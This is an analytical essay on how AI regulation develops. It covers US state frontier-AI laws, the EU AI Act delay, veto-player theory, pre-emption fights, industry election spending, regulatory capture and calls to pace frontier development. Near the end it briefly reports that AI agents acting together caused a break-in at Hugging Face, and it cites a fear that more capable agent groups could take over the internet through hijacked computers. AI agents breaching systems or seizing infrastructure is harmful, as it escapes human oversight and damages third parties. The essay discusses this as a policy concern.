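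Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Each step benefits somewhat different people. SB 53 mainly helps employees who report dangers and outsiders, such as researchers and legislators, who want to know what the companies are doing. Developers that already published frameworks had little new to do, and their rivals now have to catch up. Faster reports under the RAISE Act could help third parties if officials can warn them in time. For instance, if an AI agent entered a company's systems, the company could change its passwords within three days instead of two weeks.

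The Illinois audits create a market for auditors and for evaluators such as METR. These organisations could play the same role as solar companies in Germany. They would profit from stricter audit rules elsewhere, and they could tell legislators from experience which records auditors need to see. They would also know which law created their work, unlike the people near Ford's battery plants.

AI auditors would be far smaller than the companies they audit. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who is too strict may lose the contract. Lock-in is also possible, because auditors earn money while companies keep building new models. A long pause in development would threaten that income, much as a carbon price threatened the subsidies of German renewable energy companies.

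The evidence on whether one step made the next easier is mixed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California adopted SB 53. That version would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December only after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's, and said that it built on California's framework. Having California's law to copy probably made it easier for her to sign, but it also gave her a reason to ask for a weaker law, and so partly limited how strict New York's became.

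Illinois fits the theory better. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that included yearly audits. Illinois passed a law requiring audits two years later, after two other states had passed laws without them. By then, California already required large developers to write frameworks, which auditors could check. However, AI was also much more capable in 2026 than in 2024, so legislators might have required audits anyway.

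Federal law lets California ask permission to set stricter car emission standards than the national ones, and other states may then adopt them. Pahle and colleagues credit this arrangement with repeatedly tightening the national standard. No federal law gives states similar permission for AI, and Congress could override their AI laws.

The largest problem with building rules in steps may be the time it takes. Countries took 5 to 18 years on average to move from other climate policies to a carbon price. The states have been much faster on AI, with about two years between SB 53 taking effect and the first Illinois audits. But if the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's model began in January 2027, it would end in the middle of 2028, when auditors might still be working on their first reports.

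### What deployment builds in the meantime

While legislators take small steps towards stricter rules, AI companies are creating groups with reasons to oppose those rules: customers who build products on AI models, investors who buy shares, and suppliers who build data centres and power plants. When Anthropic's public model was unavailable for 19 days in June, businesses that depended on it learned how a strict limit might harm them.

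Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 gives one measure of what is at stake. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, and at that rate it would take about 13 years to bring in that much. This one company's commitments are comparable in size to the Inflation Reduction Act's incentives for the whole country.

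These commitments are future income for the suppliers. If a limit on AI development made Anthropic default on even 5 percent of them, suppliers would lose about $45 billion, so they and the banks that lend to them would have good reason to lobby against the limit. Anthropic has called for rules to slow the whole industry, but it has also signed contracts that it can probably pay for only if the industry keeps growing quickly.

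The $895 billion indicates how much money depends on continued growth, and therefore how many powerful companies would want to influence any limit. It is not what a strict rule would cost, because the spending covers many years and a rule that limited only capability research would let Anthropic use its chips to serve customers. Suppliers could also resell some of the rest.

Deployment creates opponents of AI as well as supporters. Residents in many American towns have organised against data centres, and people harmed by AI products may demand stricter rules. But most of them have less money than the suppliers, and many live far from one another. By Pierson's reasoning, each new contract adds to the suppliers' advantage, so a limit would be easier to pass now than after another few years of investment.

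Governments can influence this before they pass a limit. A company that thought a limit on research was likely could ask for contracts that let it cancel orders, and its suppliers would then build less in anticipation of growing demand. This resembles Dodyk's result that polluters who expect a tax invest in ways that weaken opposition to it. It works only if companies believe the government will pass the limit and won't postpone it.

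### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union has given companies some reason to doubt that. Its AI Act became law in 2024, with duties that start on different dates. In mid-2026 the Union passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI in products such as medical devices. The current dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

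| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Rules for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for some systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

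Much of the pressure for delay came from European companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, had asked for a delay in June, and so had Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson. In September, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The European Commission at first refused but proposed the postponement in November. Consumer and digital rights groups opposed weakening the law.

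Airbus and Mercedes-Benz mainly use AI rather than develop the most advanced models, so their part in the campaign fits the idea that deployment creates customers who resist later limits. But they also had a practical complaint that most of the law's official technical standards didn't exist. A company that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Digital Omnibus gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

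The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They have no official standards either, but a code of practice was ready in July 2025, so developers could show that they complied. These rules also affect far fewer companies, most of them American, so European industry probably resisted less.

The EU passed the AI Act's strict duties for high-risk systems before it had the means to carry them out. Germany's environment ministry, by contrast, had worked with a modest renewable energy law since 1991 when it designed the much larger one of 2000. A slower start in the EU, with the standards first and the duties afterwards, might have avoided a public retreat.

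The postponement gives companies that sell or use high-risk systems another 12 to 16 months without the full cost of compliance. Companies that prepared early have spent money that their rivals could save or spend later. Job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection against faulty systems, and most of them had no part in the debate.

Even some critics of the AI Act think the delay solved little. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In October 2026 the standards bodies published a first standard, on how companies that provide AI should manage quality, but the others were still in development. If those aren't ready by December 2027, companies can make the same case for another postponement, and they will have another year of AI use to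 defend.

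## Who can block a change

The European Union could postpone its rules for high-risk AI only because the European Parliament and the member states' governments both agreed. If either had refused, the first of those rules would have taken effect in August 2026 as planned. Because the strict law had already passed, the companies that wanted more time had to persuade everyone who could block a change.

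In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1995) uses the term "veto players" for the people and bodies that must all agree before the status quo, meaning the rules now in force, can change. The paper distinguishes institutional veto players, such as a president, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition government. Tsebelis developed the theory into a book, *Veto Players* (2002), which uses it to compare countries as different as the United States and Denmark.

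### A president, a senate and a house

Suppose a country rates its AI rules from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a near-total ban). The president's ideal is 2, the senate's is 5 and the house's is 8. Each prefers whichever rule is closer to its ideal, and all three must consent to any change.

The president's ideal rule is 2 and the house's is 8, so no rule from 2 to 8 can change. The president would block anything stricter, and the house would block anything milder. The same people with the same preferences can therefore end up with a rule of 2 or 8, depending on which rule was in place first.

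If the country has no rules, the president, senate and house can agree on a change. The president's preferred position is 2, so the president prefers anything between 0 and 4 to having no rules, which is position 0. The senate and house would each accept anything up to 10. All three therefore prefer any change between 0 and 4 to the status quo. Political scientists call this set of changes the winset.

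Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because a new player can only remove options. A court with an ideal of 1 would cut the range to between 0 and 2, while one with an ideal of 6 would make no difference because it would accept everything the other three accept.

Whoever makes the proposal can pick the point in the range that suits them best. This table shows the result if each player accepts any proposal that leaves it no worse off:

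| Status quo | Changes all three prefer | President proposes | Senate proposes | House proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | between 0 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | none | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | none | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | between 6 and 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The right to propose matters a lot when the status quo is extreme, but not when any change would be blocked. In a country without rules, a president who proposes first gets a policy of 2, and the house can never raise it. If the house proposes first, it gets a policy of 4, which is just as permanent. A house that foresaw this might reject the 2 and hold out for more.

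The example counts against building AI rules in steps only if everyone's preferences stay fixed, because then a mild first law would use up the only chance for a stricter one. Policy sequencing is supposed to change those preferences. If a few years under a rule of 2 moved the president's ideal to 4, all three would prefer any rule between 2 and 6 to the existing one. So a modest first law is a good idea only if it is likely to win over whoever would block the second.

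### Who has to ask

In most places, an AI company can release a model without anyone's permission. People who want to require new safeguards therefore need the consent of everyone who can block the change, while a company that opposes the safeguards needs only one of them to refuse. If the law required approval before release, companies that wanted to deploy would have to get consent instead.

Suppose three bodies must approve a change, and each is 60 percent likely to approve it, independently of the others. The change then has a 0.6³, or about 22 percent, chance of passing, whichever side wants it. Real veto players aren't independent, since one party may control all three, so the chance is often higher.

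Prior approval only partly mirrors default permission. A drug company has to convince only the FDA that its medicine is ready, which is easier than convincing both chambers of Congress and the president. But a company that wants to abolish the approval requirement itself has to go through Congress.

AI companies already face something like prior approval when they build data centres, which usually need local permits. Opponents of AI have found data centres far easier to stop than models. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, though many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills and noise.

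### How well the theory predicts

Tsebelis tested the theory in 1999 on labour laws in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties stood further apart passed fewer significant laws on working time and working conditions, as the theory predicts. In 1998 Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found a similar pattern in taxation. When rich countries cut their top tax rates in the late 1980s, those with several veto players cut them less.

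The American evidence is less consistent. David Mayhew counted major federal laws from 1946 to 1990 and found roughly 12 in each two-year Congress, whether or not one party controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. This seems to contradict the theory, since a president from the other party should block more bills. One answer is that a Senate minority can delay most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, so the opposition party can usually block bills even when it controls neither chamber nor the presidency. Sarah Binder later measured gridlock as the share of prominent issues on which Congress failed to act, and found that divided government made it worse, as did disagreement between the House and the Senate.

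The theory is better at predicting when change will be hard than when it will happen. A government with a single veto player is free to change the law but may be satisfied with the current one.

Steffen Ganghof argued in 2003 that studies of veto players often identify them, and decide what they want, in ways that are hard to justify. The same problem could easily arise here, because nobody has placed American politicians on a ten-point scale of AI strictness, and it is easy to assume that a politician who vetoes a bill wanted weaker rules. The simple example also leaves out bargains in which a politician accepts an unwelcome AI law in exchange for something unrelated.

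A law can protect people less and less as the world changes, even if the law itself stays the same. Jacob Hacker showed this in 2004 using American social policy, and called it drift. Drift matters especially for AI, because a law that made sense for the models of 2024 may cover little of what the models of 2027 can do. A veto player who blocks an update therefore lets the law's protection weaken even though its wording stays the same.

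### California's governor says no

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

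Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, softened the bill in August 2024 after Anthropic and others asked for changes. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house, or 54 of the Assembly's 80 members, and fewer than 50 had voted for the bill. The legislature had not overridden a veto for more than four decades, so in practice Newsom's veto was final.

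Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Those objections are about what to regulate rather than how strictly. But a year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers, and this suggests that strictness was a large part of the problem. A governor can only accept or refuse what the legislature sends, and Wiener's second bill was one that Newsom preferred to no law.

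The veto benefited the few companies that could afford to train such models, along with their investors. Small firms and researchers who build on free downloadable models may also have gained, if the bill would have discouraged developers from releasing them. Employees who wanted to report dangers waited a year longer for legal protection. Anyone the audits would have made safer is still waiting, since the first audits that any state law requires are due in Illinois in 2028.

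### Overriding the states

Once states had passed AI laws, the companies that disliked them needed a change. Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), but this usually takes a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. A state law needs only one state's legislature and governor, and a company that sells nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. So safety campaigners can try one state after another, while the industry needs a federal law.

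Federal officials have tried several times to block state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them.

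An order like that can pressure states but can't repeal their laws. The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt at pre-emption since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts can strike down state laws, however, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a case over Colorado's AI law that was under way in October.

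The White House has also tried persuasion. Early in 2026 it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A president has no formal power over a state bill, but a legislator from the same party may not want to defy him. Fiefia defied him anyway and later won a seat in the state senate.

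The most serious attempt at a deal came in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft law that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft, the Great American AI Act, ran to 269 pages. It would have frozen state laws on AI development but required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also have put some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

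House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it too. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Yet its audits would have been more frequent than those in Illinois. The offer probably failed because audits address catastrophic risks, while many people value state laws for protecting consumers and workers.

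The three-year limit was a significant concession because the companies would have needed everyone's consent again to extend the freeze. Unless Congress renewed it, states could have regulated again once it expired. The ten-year ban conceded much less, since ten years is a very long time in AI.

No federal override of state AI laws had passed by early December 2026. The Democrats won control of Congress in November and will hold both chambers from January (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Either chamber can then block a pre-emption bill that offers little in return, and President Trump can veto strict safeguards. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith and two co-authors expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, though they think a federal standard is possible. That standard would probably have to resemble the June draft but give the Democrats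 more.

For now, inaction benefits people in states with AI laws, and to some extent people elsewhere when companies follow one set of procedures nationwide. Developers have to pay to comply with several laws, which is hardest for smaller companies unless a law exempts them, as the main provisions of New York's and California's laws do.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

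Congress or the president could block the bill. A committee could decline to take it up, a majority of the House could vote it down, and 41 senators could prevent a vote. President Trump, who had just signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading AI companies, would very likely veto it. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

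As long as Congress passes no law, developers can continue without permission, which benefits their investors and suppliers. If Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, many old and sick people also gain from inaction. Everyone bears the danger, including people in other countries, who are not represented in Congress.

If the ban did pass, the same obstacles would protect it. A company that wanted to build superintelligence would need the House, 60 senators and the president to change the law. The difficulty of repeal is the main attraction for the bill's supporters, since a ban that Congress could easily repeal would do little against companies in a race. It is also the best reason for caution. If researchers found a reliable way ten years later to make superintelligence safe, 41 senators could still keep the ban, and people dying of diseases that superintelligence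 might cure would have to wait.

### Spending on elections

A campaign that can't persuade someone who can block a change can try to replace them. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). This was about as much as Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter.

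Much of the money went to two opposing networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its founding committee raised $50.3 million between August and December 2025, according to Leading the Future's filing (2026) with the Federal Election Commission. The biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

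Public First wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to its parent organisation, Public First Action, which "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

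The figures below for the Leading the Future network come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and those for Public First come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Both trackers use federal filings. The amount Public First raised is a claim by its parent organisation, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
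|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $80.8 million | $80 million by June, not all for elections |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | at least $26.4 million |
| Largest single race | about $8 million against Alex Bores | about $15 million for Alex Bores |

The $26.4 million combines $18.5 million for the network's Democratic arm with $7.9 million for its Republican arm, the latter figure from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Stan also counts other groups and gives a total of $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 seats in Congress.

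Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running in a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives. His race accounted for more than 40 percent of the $50.7 million that Sledge found the two networks had spent on primaries. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that race the networks became more cautious. By 29 October, a few days before the general election, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into its contested races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that public anger at AI was the likely reason. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won.

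These results are weak evidence about how well the spending works. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost, but Republicans were losing across the country. Earlier in the year, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. That record is also weak evidence, because a group that wants members of Congress to be grateful to it will back people who are likely to win anyway.

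Money could also influence politicians who never face an attack. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and nobody can count the bills that go unwritten for this reason. Such deterrence would help a company that wants no new safeguards, because one reluctant committee chair may be enough to block a bill. It is less useful to Leading the Future's campaign for a national law, which needs active support in both parties. The network accordingly has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

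### The worry about a single regulator

A legislature could avoid negotiating every new safeguard by creating an agency to set the rules or approve new models. Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the White House, argues against this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He fears that a central regulator would become a "legal chokepoint", where any group threatened by AI could obstruct the technology.

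Such groups include lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, and some are among the most powerful lobbies in America. They could ask the agency to slow AI down or to make its products less useful. For example, a rule might require a licensed lawyer to check every legal document an AI writes. Lawyers would keep their fees, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose a cheap alternative. Ball thinks these groups have every right to make their case, but that elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

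Veto-player theory partly supports his worry. If the invented country let an agency set the rule, the agency could choose anything from 2 to 8, and the president, the senate and the house would never all agree to overturn it. A lobby that captured the agency could therefore keep what it had won for a long time. AI developers might also capture the agency and hold the rule at 2. Ball accepts that regulated companies often shape their own rules, especially in technical fields, though he thinks technology companies have rarely asked for new regulation to keep competitors out.

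The objection is much stronger against a regulator for all uses of AI than against one that deals only with catastrophic risks. A lawyers' association could easily find a reason to restrict legal chatbots if the agency's job were to protect consumers, but it would struggle if the agency could act only on risks like biological weapons and loss of control. Agencies tend to acquire new duties, so a legislature would have to write the limits carefully. Avoiding a central regulator would not remove the obstacles, because state boards that license doctors and lawyers can already restrict AI in their fields.

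In Ball's alternative, which builds on work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the government authorises several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification is voluntary, and it protects a developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. The certifiers compete, so a lobby that wanted to obstruct AI would have to capture several of them. Ball adds that private bodies could adopt new technology faster than a government agency and would depend less on Congress for money.

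Competing certifiers may also attract developers by asking less of them. The proposal includes safeguards against this, and government oversight would help if officials were willing to withdraw a certifier's authorisation. Developers' protection from lawsuits is harder to justify to third parties. Someone who lost their savings to a fraud run with a certified model could not sue the developer, only the criminal, who may be impossible to find.

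The plan would be easier to pass than a licensing law because developers who dislike it can stay out. But the most reckless company could also stay out and keep releasing models without a certificate, though it would face more lawsuits than its rivals.

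## How early movers shape the rules

Moving first can bring an advantage in regulation in four ways. A company that already tests its own models can offer private certifiers the standard they need. A new law may exempt products already on sale, or cost newcomers more than it costs the leader. And the first government to pass a law may set the terms for other governments.

### Products already on the market

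Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule, or giving it longer to comply. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act does both:

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Nothing new, unless the design changes significantly |
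| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | the same | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect, so the duties applied to it from the start. A model released a week earlier would have had two more years to comply. The extra time matters little to frontier developers, who usually replace a model well within two years.

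The exemption for high-risk systems is worth much more, because for private users it has no end date. An employer might keep the same hiring software for ten years. Under the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a company that lawfully sold one copy before the cut-off can keep selling identical ones, while a rival that enters in 2028 has to meet the full requirements. The proposal also tied the cut-off to the start of the duties, so postponing them by 16 months gave companies that much longer to release systems that may never have to comply.

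A company loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design, so a company that discovers its software treats older applicants unfairly may hesitate to rebuild it.

American power stations show how this can go wrong. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national standards for new plants but mostly spared existing ones, which legislators expected to close eventually, and many stayed open for decades. The US Government Accountability Office found that in 2010, generating units from 1978 or earlier produced 45 percent of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide. They emitted more than three and a half times as much per megawatt-hour as newer units.

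The exemption explains only part of that gap, since the older units also burned more coal. In 1993 the economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants had led utilities to keep old ones longer, but found no significant effect of a plant's age on emissions. The law did cover old plants that their owners substantially modified, which led to years of argument about what counted as routine maintenance. In 1999 the government sued several utilities over it. The AI Act could lead to similar disputes, because companies often update their software.

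Legislators often have to grandfather existing products to pass a law at all, since the products' owners would otherwise fight it. Setting an end date for the exemption, like the one for public authorities, could win much of the same support with less harm to the public.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write such policies. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish one, and New York followed.

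In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended starting with disclosure laws and adding stricter rules later. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Now that the risks are clearer, Amodei wants rules like those for aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for dangers in four areas, and the government could block a release.

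Companies also copy one another's safety practices even when no law requires it. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is plausible in a market where researchers are scarce, but the evidence is one employer's recollection.

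A company gains when a law copies its practice, because it has already hired the staff and written the procedures. The public gains too, since the company's rivals can no longer skip the work. But a law modelled on what companies already do tends to include only the parts they find tolerable. SB 53, for example, has no equivalent of Anthropic's early promise to pause, so the law did not prevent the company from dropping that promise.

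### Costs that weigh more on rivals

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, which is called regulatory capture. Suppose a rule raises the price of a service by $2 a year for 100 million customers, and four companies share the $200 million equally. Each company gains $50 million a year and has a strong reason to lobby for the rule, while hardly any customer will write a letter to save $2. Stigler's examples included the American aviation regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

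Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. It often works through expertise, control of the agenda, and people who move between the industry and its regulator, as Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. All three are present in AI, where a few companies employ many of the people who understand the strongest models.

A rule can also help a large company by raising its rivals' costs more than its own. Suppose complying with an AI law costs every developer $10 million a year. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about 0.015 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half. New York's revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt the start-up. A company just above the threshold would spend 2 percent, over 130 times Anthropic's share but still little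 compared with what it would pay for chips.

Some evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Economists who studied Google's app store found that about a third of apps disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues studied companies that supply websites with tools such as advertising and analytics. They found that in the law's first week, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of that change had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising.

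Large technology companies lobbied against parts of the GDPR, so it seems unlikely that they captured it. A rule can drive out small companies even if nobody intended it to. Some of the lost apps may also have been careless with people's data.

Rivals' costs also depend on whether they can build on existing models, including downloadable Chinese ones. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now helps lead President Trump's council of science advisers, objected to labelling these Chinese models as products of stolen intellectual property. His reason, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), was that American companies such as Cursor and Thinking Machines had built on one of them. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Restricting such models could protect companies that sell closed ones,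 but it could also reduce misuse, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't settle whether the restriction is a good idea.

### When one government's law spreads

A company that has to change its product to comply with a large market's law may find it cheapest to sell the changed version everywhere. Other governments may also copy the law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because EU rules have often spread in both ways.

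Whether a company applies EU rules to its product worldwide depends partly on the cost of maintaining two versions. If a separate version for the rest of the world costs $30 million a year to maintain, the company will sell one version when following EU rules outside the EU costs $20 million, and two when it costs $50 million.

When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of it would spread abroad through both companies' products and other countries' laws. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices and some worker-management systems outside the EU, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the law, and expected the EU to have more influence than either country. They also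 raised the possibility of a "California effect", in which California's laws influence US federal law.

The main prediction about products is still untested, because the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Early evidence from general-purpose models is mixed. Most of the large American developers signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. The code calls for a safety framework, and a company that has written one for the EU has little reason to write a very different one for California. But Meta refused to sign. Companies can also respond to strict rules by leaving Europeans out, as Meta did in 2024 when it excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for some of its downloadable models.

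The record on laws is also mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, and Vietnam has passed a law that sorts systems by risk. Brazil's senate approved a similar bill in December 2024. But Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Japan chose a much lighter law. China has no general AI law, but it began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, before the EU did. In the United States, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it. California has had more influence there, at least on New York's rules for frontier developers.

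When rules spread like this, people in other countries can get safer products without their own governments having to write and pass the law. They also get the law's mistakes, and they had no vote on it. A small country has even less choice if companies ship the European version there.

### A release that nobody uses

A company might also influence a rule by releasing something that changes what the regulator has to worry about. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies markets where people let language models negotiate for them. Two players, Alice and Bob, each pick a model. A regulator sets the rules, such as how many rounds the negotiation lasts and whether the models can message each other.

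In their main example, the regulator wants the fairest outcome. With four models available, Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the old rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to other rules, under which neither player uses the new model and fairness is 0.990. But Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. She gains from a model that nobody uses, because the regulator had to change the rules to guard against it. The researchers call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

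To see how common it is, they used an existing collection of 80,100 simulated games between 13 language models, covering bargaining, trade and persuasion. They made more than 50,000 comparisons, each time adding a model to those available and letting the regulator choose the rules again. Many releases helped one player and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model. After 43 to 53 percent of all releases, the old rules were no longer the best.

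Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. The share rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent in bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, and from 18.3 to 35.7 percent in persuasion games where it wanted efficiency. The regulator's best response was sometimes to ban a different model and also change the rules, so the release had more ways to affect the outcome. The effect became rarer once the regulator could ban enough models.

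The simulation shows that such an opportunity exists, but not that any company has used it. Nobody in the data chose a release to influence a regulator. The simulated regulator also knows every outcome in advance and can change the rules immediately, which no legislature can do. If changing the rules took two years, Alice would use her new model in the meantime.

### The call to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing capability gains, but not permanently stopping them, so that safety work can catch up.

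Amodei took up the idea in September. In 2023 a pause had made little sense to him, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could go wrong together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet through hijacked computers.

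The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the leaders of the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace.

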